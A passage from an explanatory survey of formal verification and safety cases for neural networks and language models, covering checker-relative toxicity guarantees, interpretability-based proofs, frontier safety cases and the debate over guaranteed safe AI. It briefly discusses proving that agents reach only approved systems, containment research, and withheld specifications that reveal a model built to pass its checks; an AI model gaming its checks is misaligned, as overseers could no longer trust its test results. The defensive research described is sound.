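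The method needs only next-token probabilities, so it works for any architecture that supplies them. A team could therefore make this kind of claim without addressing the attention problem, but it would still need a checking program. In the toxicity task, an answer was unacceptable if a classifier called Detoxify gave it, or any beginning of it, a score of at least 0.5. Wadhwa and colleagues say that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that their guarantees are relative to the checker. They add that ordinary benchmarks use the same checkers, which is a fair reply to anyone who prefers benchmarks but doesn't make Detoxify a definition of harm.

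### Proofs that use the network's mechanism

Another approach starts from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights carry out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one single-head attention layer, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks learned to give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and to copy whatever they attended to. A 9 therefore gets about 140 times the attention of a 5.

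Each proof has two parts. The first part is a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates accuracy, whatever the weights. In the second part, a computer runs that calculation on the trained weights. Only the second part has to be repeated after retraining, so the first is evidence about the architecture.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
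| Nothing; it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division of the network into three paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also how the individual paths work | 2 million | 70.2% |

Shorter proofs give weaker bounds because the explanation doesn't account for small parts of the network. The proof has to assume that their effects combine in the worst possible way. If ten of these parts can each shift a score by 0.1, their effects may nearly cancel in practice, but the proof must allow for a total shift of 1. Gross and colleagues see this as the main obstacle to applying such proofs to larger models.

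They also had to write the arguments by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to derive them automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that breaks the original network's internal values into simpler features. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gives a useful bound for a single layer of a certain type, but the errors for the whole model are so large that the bound is meaningless.

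Explanations can also be less general than they first appear. Other researchers had identified two attention heads in GPT-2 that detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with ε = 0.0005. They could prove that the first head's attention stayed on the same token in all 60 sentences, but could prove this for the second head in only one.

### Design conformity and frontier safety cases

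Engineers can check the design conformity of a language model in almost the same way as that of other neural networks, by comparing its operators, shapes and number formats with the design document. Comparing the operators matters because every shape and parameter count remains correct even if a programmer forgets the mask that stops a token from attending to later ones.

However, the document has to cover more than the network. The *BEAVER* results, for example, hold only at temperature 1, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that behaviour also depends on prompts, retrieved documents and tools. A company that uses another firm's model may not know when the model changes, and then it has no fixed design to check against.

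Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies to build templates for safety cases, including safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The templates list formal methods as one of seven kinds of evidence, along with test results, evidence about internal mechanisms, comparisons, expert judgement, models of the system and operational data. Lee and colleagues recommend deductive reasoning for architecture and controls, and statistical or explanatory reasoning for model evaluations. They describe a general shift from justifying safety by a system's design to justifying it by observed behaviour.

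Such arguments are often comparative, for example that an AI system makes no more mistakes than the officials it replaced. A comparison doesn't require a full specification, but it supports a safety claim only to the extent that the baseline is safe, and the baseline's safety may never have been assessed.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) looks at frontier safety cases from the perspective of older safety-critical industries, and stresses that a safety case should accompany a system from the start of development until retirement. This is a useful correction because a team that begins its argument only when the model is ready for testing has lost the chance to choose a design that is easier to check.

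### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want much stronger evidence than this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes combining a safety specification, a world model that predicts the effects of the AI system's actions, and a verifier that shows that the specification holds in that model. The guarantee may be a full proof or a proved limit on the probability of failure. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) already required formal descriptions of the system, its environment and the property to be verified.

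The programme's best argument is that the verifier may not need to examine the network at all. If an AI system writes a braking controller, engineers can verify the controller and ignore the billions of weights that produced it, so the system itself can remain opaque.

Sceptics have three main objections:

- **The specification.** *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) supports formal verification, but says that specifying safety for society as a whole may first need progress on modelling how people think and what they believe.
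- **The world model.** *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) notes that designers know an AI system's environment only in part. To judge a chatbot's medical advice, the model would have to predict what a patient does with it.
- **Limits of proof.** *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound proof system fails on some cases that contain more information than it can handle, however much computing power is available.

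The third objection seems the weakest. Like NP-completeness, it shows that some cases are infeasible to verify, and designers can try to build systems that aren't among them. The other two are serious for an assistant that talks to millions of people about any topic, but less so for a small controller. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly argues that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, but that the research is worth continuing, including work on proofs about AI-written code and containment.

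### Would cheaper proofs help?

AI systems now help to write machine-checked proofs, which removes much of the labour. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects coding agents to make formal verification affordable for the infrastructure around AI models. Engineers could prove, for example, that an agent can reach only approved systems, or that a process cannot read certain files. These properties can be specified precisely, and the proofs hold whatever the network outputs. The laser scanner gives the parking car similar protection, because it can stop the car regardless of what the detector outputs.

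Cheaper proofs could also help with networks themselves, for instance by making it practical to verify the code that calculates a verifier's bounds.

They would not supply a definition of harm. A team could prove that a chatbot never uses any word on a banned list, and the chatbot could still give dangerous instructions in other words. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026), which uses AI assistants and Lean to establish results in a mathematical theory of consciousness, identifies the same kind of problem as its main hazard: "correct reasoning about an object that cannot support the intended conclusion".

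When proofs take little effort to produce, a team can at least check many partial specifications instead of a few. *ARCHES* suggests withholding some of these specifications from the developers and using them as an independent test. If a model satisfies all the properties its developers knew about but fails half of the withheld ones, the developers probably built it to pass the checks.
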